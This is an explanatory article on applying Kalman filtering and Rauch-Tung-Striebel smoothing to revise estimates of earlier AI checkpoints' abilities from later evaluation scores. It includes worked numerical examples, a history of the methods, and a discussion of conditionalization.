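# Filtering and Smoothing: Should Later Evaluation Results Change Estimates of Earlier AI Models?

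## Estimates made at the time and estimates made in retrospect

Filtering and smoothing are statistical methods for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. A filter estimates the quantity at each moment from the measurements available by then. A smoother re-estimates it at every moment using the complete record, including later measurements. Engineers developed both methods for tracking and control. AI evaluation now produces similar records, because developers save a model at intervals during training or release successive versions, and evaluators test each one. Each saved, fixed version is called a checkpoint, whether it comes from partway through training or from a public release. Each test result is a noisy measurement of something an evaluator wants to know, such as the model's ability at a class of tasks or its rate of unsafe behaviour.

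Three checkpoints from one training run might score 50, 52 and then 64 percent on the same questions. The evaluator would not have expected the third score from the first two. The model may have improved sharply late in the run, or it may already have been somewhat better than its early scores, which were low by bad luck. In the second case, the estimate for the first checkpoint should rise, even though nobody has tested that checkpoint again.

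How much the estimate for the first checkpoint should rise depends on the evaluator's assumptions. Suppose that ability changes between neighbouring checkpoints by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points, that each score differs from the true ability by a random error with the same standard deviation, and that the evaluator had no opinion before the first score. The estimate for the first checkpoint is then 50 after one score, about 50.7 after two and 52.25 after three. The final estimate is a weighted average of the three scores, with weights of 5/8 for the first, 2/8 for the second and 1/8 for the third. If the third checkpoint had also scored 52, 12 points lower than it did, the final estimate for the first checkpoint would have been 50.75, or 1.5 points lower.

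### Property, score and belief

The evaluator's estimate of the first checkpoint rose from 50 to 52.25, but the checkpoint did not change. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, are saved in a file. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how well human and AI judges agree on multilingual answers, notes that the order of a model's head-to-head comparisons does not matter, because its performance does not change without further training. A checkpoint's old results therefore do not become outdated the way a chess player's old games do.

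This holds only if "checkpoint" means a single fixed file, which a commercial model's name does not guarantee. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews and runs on models with fixed version names. They warn that the vendor can update what it serves under such a name. Two tests of "the same model" a month apart may therefore be tests of two different models.

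The score also differs from the property it measures. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes a benchmark result as an observation produced jointly by a model, a test and a protocol at a particular date. The score can change with the prompt, the compute budget or the judge, even if the model stays the same. Human judges matter as much as the test does. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers scoring interviews from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the main index, more than the agent's total improvement over five months.

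Even with the protocol and judge held constant, an evaluator has to specify which property they are estimating. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces a publication by the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider population of similar questions. The agency's analysis of 22 language models shows that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, because the second comparison must also allow for chance in which questions were included. Here, the property of interest, written $x_k$ for checkpoint $k$, will usually be of the generalized kind, and the score is $y_k$. If every checkpoint is tested on the same questions and those questions happen to suit the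 model family, all the scores will be too high, and averaging over more checkpoints will not remove this shared error.

A belief about $x_k$ is a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before a given piece of evidence, the posterior is the distribution after it, and the variance measures how widely a distribution spreads. In the example, the evaluator's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) for the first checkpoint falls from 4 points after seeing that checkpoint's score to about 3.2 after seeing all three scores.

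A state-space model connects the scores to the beliefs through two assumptions. The transition model describes how the property changes from one checkpoint to the next, including a random part with variance $Q$. The observation model describes how a score depends on the property, including a random error with variance $R$. If $Q$ is large, neighbouring checkpoints may differ a lot, so one provides little information about the other. A large $R$ makes a checkpoint's own score a poor measure of the property, so the estimate relies more on the scores of neighbouring checkpoints.

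*Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example of both. Zhu and colleagues fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a prompt several times and earns a reward for each success, and they want to use those attempts on prompts of medium difficulty. The unobserved property is the model's chance of success on a given prompt, expressed as log-odds. The transition model assumes that this quantity drifts randomly, with a variance proportional to the size of the latest change in the weights, because a big training step may have changed a lot and made the old estimate less reliable. The observation model treats the fraction of successful attempts as a noisy measurement whose error shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that treats each success rate as constant and discounts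 old results at a fixed rate. The earlier method's predictions missed the observed success rates by about 0.40 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new method's average error stayed well below this throughout training.

Once training is over, the three checkpoints' abilities are fixed numbers, so it is odd to model the transitions between them as random. The transition variance expresses the evaluator's uncertainty about how much the abilities differ. *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (2025) analyzes a drawback of this approach in target tracking, where researchers often test estimators by repeatedly generating new measurements from one predetermined path. In these tests, filter and smoother estimates are biased, meaning that their errors do not average to zero over the repetitions.

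Suppose the true abilities of the three checkpoints are 50, 52 and 64, and the evaluator repeats the whole exercise many times. Estimates of the first checkpoint's ability from its own score alone average 50. Estimates from all three scores average 52.25, which is 2.25 points too high, but they vary much less. Their typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is about 3.5 points, against 4 for the score alone, so retrospective estimation is still more accurate here despite the bias. It would be less accurate if the third checkpoint's true ability were above about 69, because so large a jump fits poorly with a transition model that assumes steps of 4 points. Much of the disagreement about revising old estimates is about how often such large jumps occur between real checkpoints.

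### Prediction, filtering and smoothing

What distinguishes the three kinds of estimate is the evidence each one uses. Prediction estimates a checkpoint's property from the scores of earlier checkpoints only. Filtering adds the checkpoint's own score, giving the filtered estimate $m_{k|k}$. Smoothing adds scores from after it as well, and with every score up to the last checkpoint $T$ it gives the smoothed estimate $m_{k|T}$. The difference $m_{k|T} - m_{k|k}$ is the revision, which for the first checkpoint in the example is 2.25 points. (In everyday statistics "smoothing" often means drawing a gentle curve through jagged data. A smoothed path usually does look gentler, but what defines it is the use of later evidence.)

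The purpose of an estimate usually determines whether to filter or smooth. Zhu and colleagues need to choose the next batch of prompts, and a better estimate of how hard a prompt was a hundred steps ago would not help, so they run only a filter. *StanBKT* (2026), a software package that infers from a student's right and wrong answers whether they have mastered a skill, offers both. It provides filtered estimates for adaptive lessons, where the next exercise depends on the answers so far, and smoothed estimates for studying afterwards how the student learned. Tracking a model across checkpoints is much like tracking a student, except that evaluators can go back and test an earlier checkpoint.

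Smoothing itself comes in three kinds, which Meditch (1967), in *On Optimal Linear Smoothing Theory*, sets out by their uses:

- Fixed-interval smoothing takes a completed record and re-estimates every moment in it. Meditch recommends it for analysing an experiment that is over. For AI models it would mean revising the whole history of a training run once the run has ended.
- Fixed-point smoothing follows a single moment and updates the estimate for it as new measurements arrive. Meditch has in mind some critical time in a system's operation; the counterpart here is one checkpoint of special importance, such as the one a company chose to deploy.
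- Fixed-lag smoothing produces a running estimate that always trails the newest measurement by the same interval. Telemetry and communications use it, where a short wait buys a more accurate signal. An evaluator could likewise report on each checkpoint only after seeing the next two.

Fixed-interval smoothing revises a whole series of earlier estimates. Its standard algorithm, the Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother, makes one pass forwards through the record and one pass back. When only one old checkpoint is in question, other methods can give the same estimate. *Numerically Robust Fixed-Point Smoothing Without State Augmentation* (2024) compares three methods for this case: the Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother, a filter that estimates the earlier quantity alongside the current one, and a direct forward recursion that avoids storing the whole history.

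### Training runs and release histories

Successive checkpoints from one training run are closely related. Each starts from the weights of the one before, with the same architecture and usually the same training recipe. Anyone who has the files can measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints, as Zhu and colleagues do at every step. A transition model can therefore be based on known connections between one checkpoint and the next.

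Even so, *MaP* (2025) reports that scores drop and surge sharply between checkpoints of a pretraining run, including late in training, so much that the curves for different training datasets repeatedly cross. To reduce this instability, it merges several neighbouring checkpoints into one model and tests that model. With checkpoints 12.5 billion training tokens apart, merging four to eight of them made scores on most benchmarks considerably more stable. Merging and smoothing both use information from neighbouring checkpoints, but merging creates a new model and measures it, whereas smoothing adjusts the estimate for each checkpoint without changing the checkpoint itself.

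It is not obvious whether these jumps are changes in the model or accidents of the test. A checkpoint may score lower than the ones on either side because the last stretch of training really made it worse at arithmetic, and that variation belongs in $Q$. It may instead have missed a few borderline questions that are weak evidence about arithmetic in general, and that variation belongs in $R$. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the two kinds of variation together, using the relative spread of scores over the last few checkpoints of a run, and finds that this spread tracks the variation that comes from restarting training with different random weights or reordering the data. The spread is a convenient guide to how much a benchmark's scores jump around, but it does not show how much of the variation belongs in $Q$ and how much in $R$. An evaluator who assigned all of it to $R$ would smooth away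 real dips.

Successive public releases are a harder case. Two models with consecutive version numbers may come from separate pretraining runs, with different data and a different architecture, and so resemble each other mostly in name and in the developer's methods. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened. Costa contrasts Pythia, a research suite with closely spaced checkpoints and a fixed order of training data, with frontier releases, for which the public record offers nothing comparable. Of the 27 closed models in that audit, 19 lack even an estimate of training compute. A transition model for releases therefore has to be based on the past pattern of scores, which is itself what is being estimated.

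### How later evidence reaches an earlier estimate

A later result can affect the estimate for an earlier checkpoint in three ways, and the opening example involves only one of them, the transition model. The third checkpoint's score of 64 raised the estimate for the first only because the evaluator assumed that checkpoints a few steps apart probably have similar abilities.

Later results can also change earlier estimates through parameters that the tests share. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single scale, so that a score depends on the gap between the two. If new models' results suggest that a benchmark is easier than it had seemed, a joint refit, which re-estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, can lower the estimate for an old model that did well on it. This can happen even if the old and new models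 have no common ancestry. Leaderboards built on pairwise votes behave similarly. *CHARM* (2025), which uses ratings from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, found that two models' ratings had risen by 43 and 62 points when checked again. Most of that rise is a shift in the scale, since only differences between ratings are meaningful and the gap between these two models had changed by 19 points.

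The most direct way to revise an estimate of an old model is to run a new or corrected test on its checkpoint. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, did this for the seven systems that Costa finds on both versions of its test. This approach requires access to the old checkpoint and the money and time to run it again, but no theory of how one model leads to the next.

Evaluators can take three positions on revising old estimates, depending on which of these routes they accept. The first is to keep the estimate made at the time, because it records what the evidence then supported and what any decision about the model was based on. The second is to revise it in light of later checkpoints, because the full record contains more information than the early results alone. The third is to revise it only when the measurement changes, through a corrected test, a new scale or a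 new run on the old checkpoint, and to give a later checkpoint's success no weight by itself.

No published AI evaluation appears to have run a Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother over a series of checkpoints. Zhang and Esposito come nearest. They had 2,611 interviews by their agent, scored in 14 batches between March and August 2026, and they treated the agent's reliability as an unobserved state that drifts from batch to batch. When the errors of different batches are independent, their smoother becomes the Kalman smoother, which computes the same estimates as the Rauch-Tung-Striebel method. Their errors were not quite independent, because batches that both main reviewers had scored relied on the same estimate of how much harsher one reviewer was than the other. That estimate is a parameter shared by the measurements, so the study combines two of the three routes. The reviewer correction made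 the more visible difference. The raw scores showed almost no trend, while the corrected scores rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation a month. Smoothing then made the estimates vary less from batch to batch. When the last, incomplete batch showed no critical failures in 35 recordings, the smoother treated this as one noisy reading among fourteen, whereas the firm's own summary had reported the zero without adjustment.

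Those batches came from different periods of one deployed agent's use, not from saved models, and the agent kept changing in ways that its change log did not always capture. Applying a smoother to checkpoints is therefore a proposal that combines established methods, and there is no record yet of how accurate its revised estimates are. An evaluator who still has the first checkpoint can also give it more questions instead of smoothing. Zhang and Esposito did not have that alternative, because reviewers could score the April recordings again but could not have the April version of the agent conduct another interview.

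## How the Kalman filter and the Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother work

The theory behind both methods began with the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns. A gunner must aim at where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives, using only noisy tracking data about where it has been. Kailath (1974), in *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory*, credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with the first explicit solution to such a problem, in 1942. Wiener's formulas gave the linear estimate with the smallest mean squared error. They assumed a record of measurements reaching back indefinitely, and a signal and noise that were stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour stayed the same over time. A series of AI checkpoints fits neither assumption, because it has a first member and training is meant to make later members different from earlier ones.

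Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, replaced Wiener's formulas with a recursion that updates a running estimate after each measurement. A year later, Kalman and Bucy extended it to continuous time in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*. Their filter can start at a fixed moment with a known initial uncertainty, so it also covers signals whose variance grows indefinitely, which Wiener's theory excluded. One such signal is a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a random step. It is the simplest transition model for a series of checkpoints.

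Kalman derived his filter using least squares. Särkkä and Svensson (2023) explain in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* that Bayes' rule leads to the same equations, so an evaluator can read the filter's output as a belief with a mean and a variance. They attribute the filter's success in engineering partly to its mathematics, which is much simpler than Wiener's. In 1969, the guidance system of the Apollo 11 lunar module used this kind of method to combine data from its sensors.

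In *Maximum Likelihood Estimates of Linear Dynamic Systems*, Rauch, Tung and Striebel (1965) presented the smoother that accompanies the Kalman filter. They derived the filtering and smoothing equations together, in a form suited to the digital computers of the time, and included a numerical example in which smoothing reduced the estimation errors.

### The forward pass

The linear-Gaussian model makes the two assumptions of a state-space model precise:

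$$x_k = A\,x_{k-1} + q_{k-1}, \qquad q_{k-1} \sim N(0, Q)$$

$$y_k = H\,x_k + r_k, \qquad r_k \sim N(0, R)$$

The first line is the transition model, where the matrix $A$ relates the property at one checkpoint to its value at the next. The second line is the observation model, where $H$ converts the property into an expected score. The random terms $q_{k-1}$ and $r_k$ are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent of each other and across checkpoints. Their variances, $Q$ and $R$, may differ between checkpoints.

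If the property is a single number on the same scale as the score, then $A = H = 1$ and the transition model is a random walk. Matrices are needed when the property has several parts. Särkkä and Svensson track a simulated car whose state includes its position and velocity, although the sensor measures only position. An evaluator could likewise track a model's ability and its rate of improvement while measuring only the ability.

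The filter alternates between two steps. The prediction step moves the last estimate forward through the transition model:

$$m_{k|k-1} = A\,m_{k-1|k-1}, \qquad P_{k|k-1} = A\,P_{k-1|k-1}A^\top + Q$$

For a random walk, the predicted mean equals the last estimate, and the variance grows by $Q$ because the new checkpoint may differ from the old one. The update step then brings in the new score:

$$v_k = y_k - H\,m_{k|k-1}, \qquad S_k = H\,P_{k|k-1}H^\top + R, \qquad K_k = P_{k|k-1}H^\top S_k^{-1}$$

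$$m_{k|k} = m_{k|k-1} + K_k v_k, \qquad P_{k|k} = P_{k|k-1} - K_k S_k K_k^\top$$

The quantity $v_k$ is the innovation, which is the score minus its prediction. It is the only part of the score that is news, since an evaluator who sees exactly the predicted score has no reason to move the estimate. $S_k$ is the variance the innovation should have if the model is right. The gain $K_k$ sets how much of the innovation goes into the estimate. With a single-number property it reduces to

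$$K_k = \frac{P_{k|k-1}}{P_{k|k-1} + R},$$

the share of the innovation's variance that comes from uncertainty about the checkpoint, the rest being test error. If the evaluator was very unsure what to expect, the gain is near 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the score. If the test is very noisy, the gain is near 0 and the score changes little.

In this example, an evaluator tests three checkpoints from one training run, with abilities and scores measured in percentage points. Before any testing, the evaluator expects the first checkpoint's ability to be about 60, with a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 points). The transition variance $Q$ is 8, so ability typically changes by about 2.8 points between checkpoints. The error variance $R$ is 16, which is roughly the sampling variance of a 150-question test on which the model gets 60 percent right. The scores are 64, 60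 and 73.

For the first checkpoint the gain is 16/(16 + 16), or one half. The score of 64 is 4 points above the prediction, so the estimate rises by 2 points to 62, and its variance falls from 16 to 8. The prediction for the second checkpoint is then 62, with variance 8 + 8 = 16. This is the same variance as before the first score, so the gain is again one half, and the score of 60 lowers the estimate to 61. The third score is 12 points above the prediction of 61 and raises the estimate to 67. Each filtered estimate has a variance of 8. (The starting variance is chosen to make this happen. With another starting value, the variance would have settled towards 8 over several checkpoints.)

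The filter never needs the old scores again, because the latest mean and variance summarise everything in those scores that is relevant to future checkpoints. Särkkä and Svensson emphasise how much computation this saves. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole record after every measurement gives the same answers, but the computation grows with the length of the record. The saving matters for a radar that takes readings continuously, but hardly matters for thirty checkpoints. For an evaluator, the main benefit of the recursion is that it shows where each change in an estimate came from.

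The variance equations contain no scores either, so the evaluator could have calculated all three variances before running any tests. The third innovation was more than twice its expected standard deviation of about 5.7 points, which should happen about once in thirty checkpoints if the assumptions are right. The filter raises its estimate, but the variance of that estimate is 8, the same as it would have been after a score of 61. A person might instead become less confident about the whole series after such a result.

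### The backward pass

After the third score, the filter estimates 67 for the third checkpoint but has not changed its estimates for the first two. The smoother revises those two estimates by working backwards. Its equations come from working out what the evaluator would believe about checkpoint $k$ if they knew the true ability at checkpoint $k+1$.

Using the scores up to checkpoint $k$, the evaluator has a joint belief about $x_k$ and $x_{k+1}$. The two are correlated, since the transition model builds the later one from the earlier one, and their covariance is $P_{k|k}A^\top$. For jointly Gaussian quantities, learning one shifts the mean of the other in proportion to the surprise. The constant of proportionality is the covariance divided by the variance of the quantity learned, as in ordinary regression:

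$$G_k = P_{k|k}A^\top P_{k+1|k}^{-1}$$

If the evaluator knew $x_{k+1}$, the belief about $x_k$ would have mean $m_{k|k} + G_k(x_{k+1} - m_{k+1|k})$ and variance $P_{k|k} - G_k P_{k+1|k} G_k^\top$.

The next step relies on the Markov property, the assumption that checkpoint $k$ affects later ones only through checkpoint $k+1$. If we knew $x_{k+1}$ exactly, we would learn nothing more about $x_k$ from the scores at $k+1$ and beyond, because those scores depend on $x_k$ only through $x_{k+1}$.

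In reality the evaluator does not know $x_{k+1}$, but does have a belief about it from the complete record, with mean $m_{k+1|T}$ and variance $P_{k+1|T}$. Averaging over that belief gives the Rauch-Tung-Striebel equations:

$$m_{k|T} = m_{k|k} + G_k\,(m_{k+1|T} - m_{k+1|k})$$

$$P_{k|T} = P_{k|k} + G_k\,(P_{k+1|T} - P_{k+1|k})\,G_k^\top$$

The first equation takes the difference between the evaluator's latest estimate for the next checkpoint and their original prediction for it, and adds a fraction $G_k$ of that difference to the estimate for checkpoint $k$. The second does the same for the variances. The smoothed and filtered estimates are the same at the last checkpoint, so the recursion starts there and runs back to the first.

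In the example, $G_k$ is 8/16, or one half, at both steps. The evaluator had predicted 61 for the third checkpoint and now estimates 67, so the smoother adds half of the 6-point difference to the second checkpoint's estimate, raising it from 61 to 64. The prediction for the second checkpoint had been 62, so the smoother adds half of the 2-point difference to the first checkpoint's estimate, raising it from 62 to 63. The variances become $8 + \tfrac14(8 - 16) = 6$ for the second checkpoint and $8 + \tfrac14(6 - 16) = 5.5$ for the first.

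| Checkpoint | Score | Prediction | Innovation | Filtered estimate (variance) | Smoothed estimate (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 60 | +4 | 62 (8) | 63 (5.5) |
| 2 | 60 | 62 | −2 | 61 (8) | 64 (6) |
| 3 | 73 | 61 | +12 | 67 (8) | 67 (8) |

The second checkpoint's smoothed estimate is 4 points above its score. It is also higher than the estimate for the first checkpoint, even though the first checkpoint scored better. The smoother treats part of the apparent dip as random error that lowered the second checkpoint's score.

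Smoothing does not improve the estimate for the latest checkpoint, which is often the one somebody has to make a decision about. It can considerably improve the estimates for earlier checkpoints. In Särkkä and Svensson's car example, the typical error is 0.77 for the raw position measurements, 0.43 for the filtered estimates and 0.27 for the smoothed estimates.

#### Why the smoother does not need the scores

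The backward equations contain neither $y_k$ nor $R$. Särkkä and Svensson note that the measurement model does not influence the smoother. The filtered estimate $m_{k|k}$ already includes all the information about $x_k$ from the scores up to checkpoint $k$, and the smoothed estimate for checkpoint $k+1$ adds the information from later scores. An evaluator who kept only the filtered means and variances and the transition model could therefore revise all the earlier estimates without the test results.

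The backward pass therefore cannot correct a mistake in the scores. Suppose the evaluator finds a grading bug and corrects the first checkpoint's score from 64 to 72. The stored filter output still reflects the 64, so the evaluator has to rerun the filter from the first checkpoint before smoothing again. The first checkpoint's smoothed estimate then rises from 63 to 65.75. Correcting the third score by the same 8 points would have raised that estimate by only 1 point.

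#### The path that fits best

The smoothed estimates are also the answer to a least-squares problem, which makes it easier to see what the smoother is trading off. For a linear-Gaussian model, the smoothed means are the values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ that together minimise a sum of penalties. In the example the sum is

$$\frac{(x_1 - 60)^2}{16} + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{(y_k - x_k)^2}{16} + \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{(x_{k+1} - x_k)^2}{8}.$$

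The terms penalise distance from the initial expectation, distance from the scores and large steps between checkpoints. The smoothed path of 63, 64, 67 has a total penalty of about 5.1. The filtered estimates of 62, 61, 67 lie closer to the scores, but their total penalty is about 7.4, mostly because of the final 6-point step.

Subtracting one filtered estimate from another can misstate how much a model improved between checkpoints. The filtered estimates rise 6 points between the second and third checkpoints, from 61 to 67, but the 61 was calculated without the third score. When both estimates use that score, the second is 64, so the improvement is 3 points. The other 3 points are a correction to an estimate that had been too low.

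### How far back a surprise reaches

An innovation first changes the estimate for its own checkpoint, by the gain $K$ times its size. The backward pass then multiplies that change by $G$ for every checkpoint it crosses. In the example both factors are one half, so an innovation $j$ checkpoints later moves an earlier estimate by

$$K\,G^{\,j} = 0.5^{\,j+1}$$

of its size. The next checkpoint's innovation counts for a quarter, the one after that for an eighth, and the fifth for 1/64. A 10-point surprise five checkpoints later would move the estimate by less than 0.2 points.

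These fractions account for the whole revision of the first checkpoint's estimate. The filtered estimate was 62. The second innovation, −2, lowers it by 0.5 to 61.5, and the third, +12, raises it by 1.5 to 63. When the gains vary along the record, the same reasoning applies, but the single power of $G$ becomes a product of the individual $G_k$.

The fractions apply to innovations, not raw scores, because a higher second score would also have raised the prediction for the third, making the third innovation smaller. In terms of raw scores, the first checkpoint's smoothed estimate gives a weight of 11/32 to the initial expectation, 11/32 to its own score, 6/32 to the second score and 4/32 to the third.

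Since late surprises matter so little, an evaluator can use fixed-lag smoothing, which stops revising each estimate after a set number of later checkpoints. With a lag of $L$, the final estimate for checkpoint $k$ is $m_{k|k+L}$. Moore, in a paper on fixed-lag smoothers, points out that this is a filtered estimate of the delayed signal, so an ordinary filter can compute it if its state includes the last few checkpoints.

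A shorter lag gives up more of the accuracy that smoothing can provide. Suppose the training run in the example continued for many more checkpoints with the same $Q$ and $R$. The variance of a checkpoint's estimate would be 8 when its own score arrived, 6 after one more checkpoint, 5.5 after two and about 5.4 after three. It would never fall below 5.33, however many more scores arrived. A lag of one checkpoint therefore achieves 75 percent of the possible reduction in variance, and a lag of two achieves 94 percent. After two checkpoints, all later revisions combined would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which is small compared with the estimate's remaining uncertainty of about 2.3 points.

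How quickly the benefit accumulates depends on $G$. If abilities changed more slowly, with $Q$ equal to 1 instead of 8, $G$ would settle at about 0.78. Each score would then affect the estimates of more distant checkpoints, and a lag of two would achieve only about 63 percent of the possible reduction.

A fixed lag also ignores the occasional late result that would have mattered. With a lag of one, the evaluator would have settled on 61.5 for the first checkpoint, and the 12-point surprise at the third would not have changed that estimate. But people who rely on the estimate know in advance when it will stop changing.

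### The two limits of the transition variance

One way to see what $Q$ does is to treat a later score as a poor measurement of an earlier checkpoint. The third checkpoint's score differs from the second checkpoint's ability for two reasons: the test error, with variance $R$, and whatever changed between the two checkpoints, with variance $Q$. As evidence about the second checkpoint, the 73 is therefore a measurement with variance $16 + 8 = 24$. The evaluator can combine it with the prediction of 62 and the checkpoint's own score of 60, each of which has variance 16. Weighting each number by the inverse of its variance gives

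$$\frac{3 \times 62 + 3 \times 60 + 2 \times 73}{8} = 64,$$

which is the smoothed estimate again. Särkkä and Svensson describe a general method built on this idea, the two-filter smoother, which combines a forward filter with a backward recursion that gathers the later evidence.

As $Q$ grows, the factor $G_k = P_{k|k}/(P_{k|k} + Q)$ in the backward equation shrinks towards zero, and each smoothed estimate approaches its filtered value. The gain at the second and third checkpoints rises towards 1, so their filtered estimates approach their raw scores. An evaluator who believes that consecutive checkpoints may be almost unrelated therefore has little reason to revise old estimates or to use anything except each checkpoint's own test.

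When $Q$ is zero, all the checkpoints have the same ability. $G_k$ equals 1, so the backward pass replaces every earlier checkpoint's estimate with the final one. In the example, that estimate is 64.25, the average of the initial expectation of 60 and the three scores, and its variance is 4. A test of the third checkpoint is then exactly as informative about the first checkpoint as a new test of the first would be.

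The same scores give these results under different values of $Q$, with the filtered estimate before the arrow and the smoothed estimate after it:

| $Q$ | Typical change between checkpoints | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 62 → 64.25 | 61.3 → 64.25 | 64.25 |
| 8 | 2.8 points | 62 → 63 | 61 → 64 | 67 |
| 40 | 6.3 points | 62 → 62.1 | 60.5 → 62.7 | 70.1 |
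| Without limit | no bound | 62 → 62 | 60 → 60 | 73 |

The first checkpoint's revision shrinks steadily as $Q$ increases, from 2.25 points to almost nothing, but the second checkpoint's revision is slightly larger at $Q = 8$ than at $Q = 0$. A larger $Q$ makes the filter respond more strongly to the third score but also weakens the link back to the second checkpoint. In a long random-walk record, where $G$ settles at $1 - K$, the previous estimate moves by $K(1-K)$ times the next innovation. This fraction reaches its maximum of one quarter when $Q$ is half of $R$, as it is in the example.

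$Q$ can differ between steps. Suppose the developer had started a new pretraining run between the second and third checkpoints, and the evaluator raised the transition variance for that step from 8 to 56. The filtered estimate for the third checkpoint would rise to 70.6, but $G_2$ would fall to one eighth. The smoothed estimates would be 62.2 for the second checkpoint and 62.1 for the first, so one uncertain step would prevent most of the revision to the earlier estimates. An evaluator's judgement about which releases share a common base can therefore matter more than the exact value of $Q$ elsewhere.

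The structure of the transition model matters as well. Under a random walk, a higher score later on always raises the earlier estimates. Suppose instead that the evaluator assumes steady improvement, with an unknown starting level, an unknown rate and no random part. The property now has two components, ability and rate of improvement, and the smoother fits a straight line through the scores. For three evenly spaced checkpoints and no prior opinion, the estimate for the first one is

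$$\frac{5y_1 + 2y_2 - y_3}{6}.$$

The weight on the third score is negative because a high final score implies faster improvement and therefore a lower starting point. With the scores of 50, 52 and 64 from the opening example, the straight line lowers the first checkpoint's estimate from 50 to 48.3, whereas the random walk raised it to 52.25.

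## When the filtered and smoothed estimates must agree

In the three-checkpoint example, the filter put the first checkpoint's ability at 62 and the smoother put it at 63. These estimates do not conflict, because the filter used one score and the smoother used three. The coherence condition applies only to two ways of calculating the same belief. After the third score, an evaluator can calculate a belief about the first checkpoint by running the backward pass, or by running a filter that has kept that checkpoint's ability in its state all along. If both calculations use the same model and scores, they must give the same answer.

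### Keeping the first checkpoint in the state

An ordinary filter stops estimating $x_1$ once it moves on to $x_2$. To continue estimating $x_1$, the evaluator gives the state two components: the ability of the latest checkpoint, which follows the transition model, and the ability of the first checkpoint, which stays constant. The filter equations stay the same.

Each new score now updates both components. The gain for $x_1$ is its covariance with the new score divided by the innovation variance, which is 32 at every step of the example. The covariance with the new score halves from one score to the next because each update halves the covariance between $x_1$ and the latest checkpoint.

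| Score | Innovation | Covariance with $x_1$ | Gain for $x_1$ | Mean of $x_1$ | Variance of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | +4 | 16 | 1/2 | 62 | 8 |
| 60 | −2 | 8 | 1/4 | 61.5 | 6 |
| 73 | +12 | 4 | 1/8 | 63 | 5.5 |

The last row matches the smoother's mean of 63 and variance of 5.5, although this calculation never runs backwards.

The match does not depend on the numbers, or on the Gaussian assumption. The two assumptions of a state-space model, together with the prior, define one joint distribution for all the abilities and scores:

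$$p(x_{1:T}, y_{1:T}) = p(x_1)\prod_{k=2}^{T}p(x_k \mid x_{k-1})\prod_{k=1}^{T}p(y_k \mid x_k)$$

The filter with the extra component calculates the joint belief about $x_1$ and the latest ability, one score at a time:

$$p(x_1, x_{k+1} \mid y_{1:k+1}) \propto p(y_{k+1} \mid x_{k+1})\int p(x_{k+1} \mid x_k)\,p(x_1, x_k \mid y_{1:k})\,dx_k$$

After the last score, averaging over $x_T$ leaves $p(x_1 \mid y_{1:T})$. The smoother reaches its answer through a different recursion:

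$$p(x_k \mid y_{1:T}) = \int p(x_k \mid x_{k+1}, y_{1:k})\,p(x_{k+1} \mid y_{1:T})\,dx_{k+1}$$

At $k = 1$ this is also $p(x_1 \mid y_{1:T})$. Both recursions only apply the rules of conditional probability to the joint distribution above, which implies a single belief about $x_1$ given all the scores. Evaluators can use this to check software. If the two calculations differ by more than rounding error, at least one contains a mistake or an approximation.

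### Refusing to revise

Suppose an evaluator accepts the model and all three scores, but still describes the first checkpoint's ability with a mean of 62 and a variance of 8. Before the third test, their joint belief already implied a mean of 63 and a variance of 5.5 if the third score turned out to be 73. The evaluator has therefore violated conditionalization, the rule that the belief after learning something should equal the earlier belief conditional on it.

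Philosophers often defend conditionalization with a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone would accept at their own odds and that together guarantee a loss. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes the version in which the bets are made at different times. In the checkpoint example, the bet could be on whether the first checkpoint's ability is above 62. After two scores, the probability of this under the model is 0.665, conditional on a third score of 73. The evaluator should therefore pay 66.5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the ability is above 62, with the sale cancelled if the third score is anything else. If the third score is 73 and the evaluator returns to the old estimate, their probability falls to one half, so they will sell the ticket for 50 cents and lose 16.5 cents. A side bet on the third score can spread this loss over all the possible scores,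 so that the evaluator loses a little whatever happens.

The argument assumes that the evaluator still believes the transition model. A score 12 points above its prediction might instead persuade them that abilities change more between checkpoints than they had thought. People can reconsider evidence they already have, and Troffaes and Goldstein point out in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle* that nothing in the probability formalism makes later beliefs equal earlier conditional ones. An evaluator who keeps the estimate of 62 because they now reject the transition model is not contradicting themselves. But they need to say which assumption they have given up, and the estimate of 67 for the third checkpoint also relied on it.

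### Why the expected revision is zero

The same joint distribution limits what an evaluator can expect of revisions that have not happened yet. At checkpoint $k$ the later scores are unknown, so the eventual smoothed estimate is unknown too. Its expected value is

$$E[m_{k|T} \mid y_{1:k}] = E\big[\,E[x_k \mid y_{1:T}] \,\big|\, y_{1:k}\big] = E[x_k \mid y_{1:k}] = m_{k|k}.$$

The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations. The evaluator's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely they think each one is, so the expected revision is zero. An evaluator who already expects to lower an old estimate next month, perhaps because the grader has turned out to be lenient, should lower it today.

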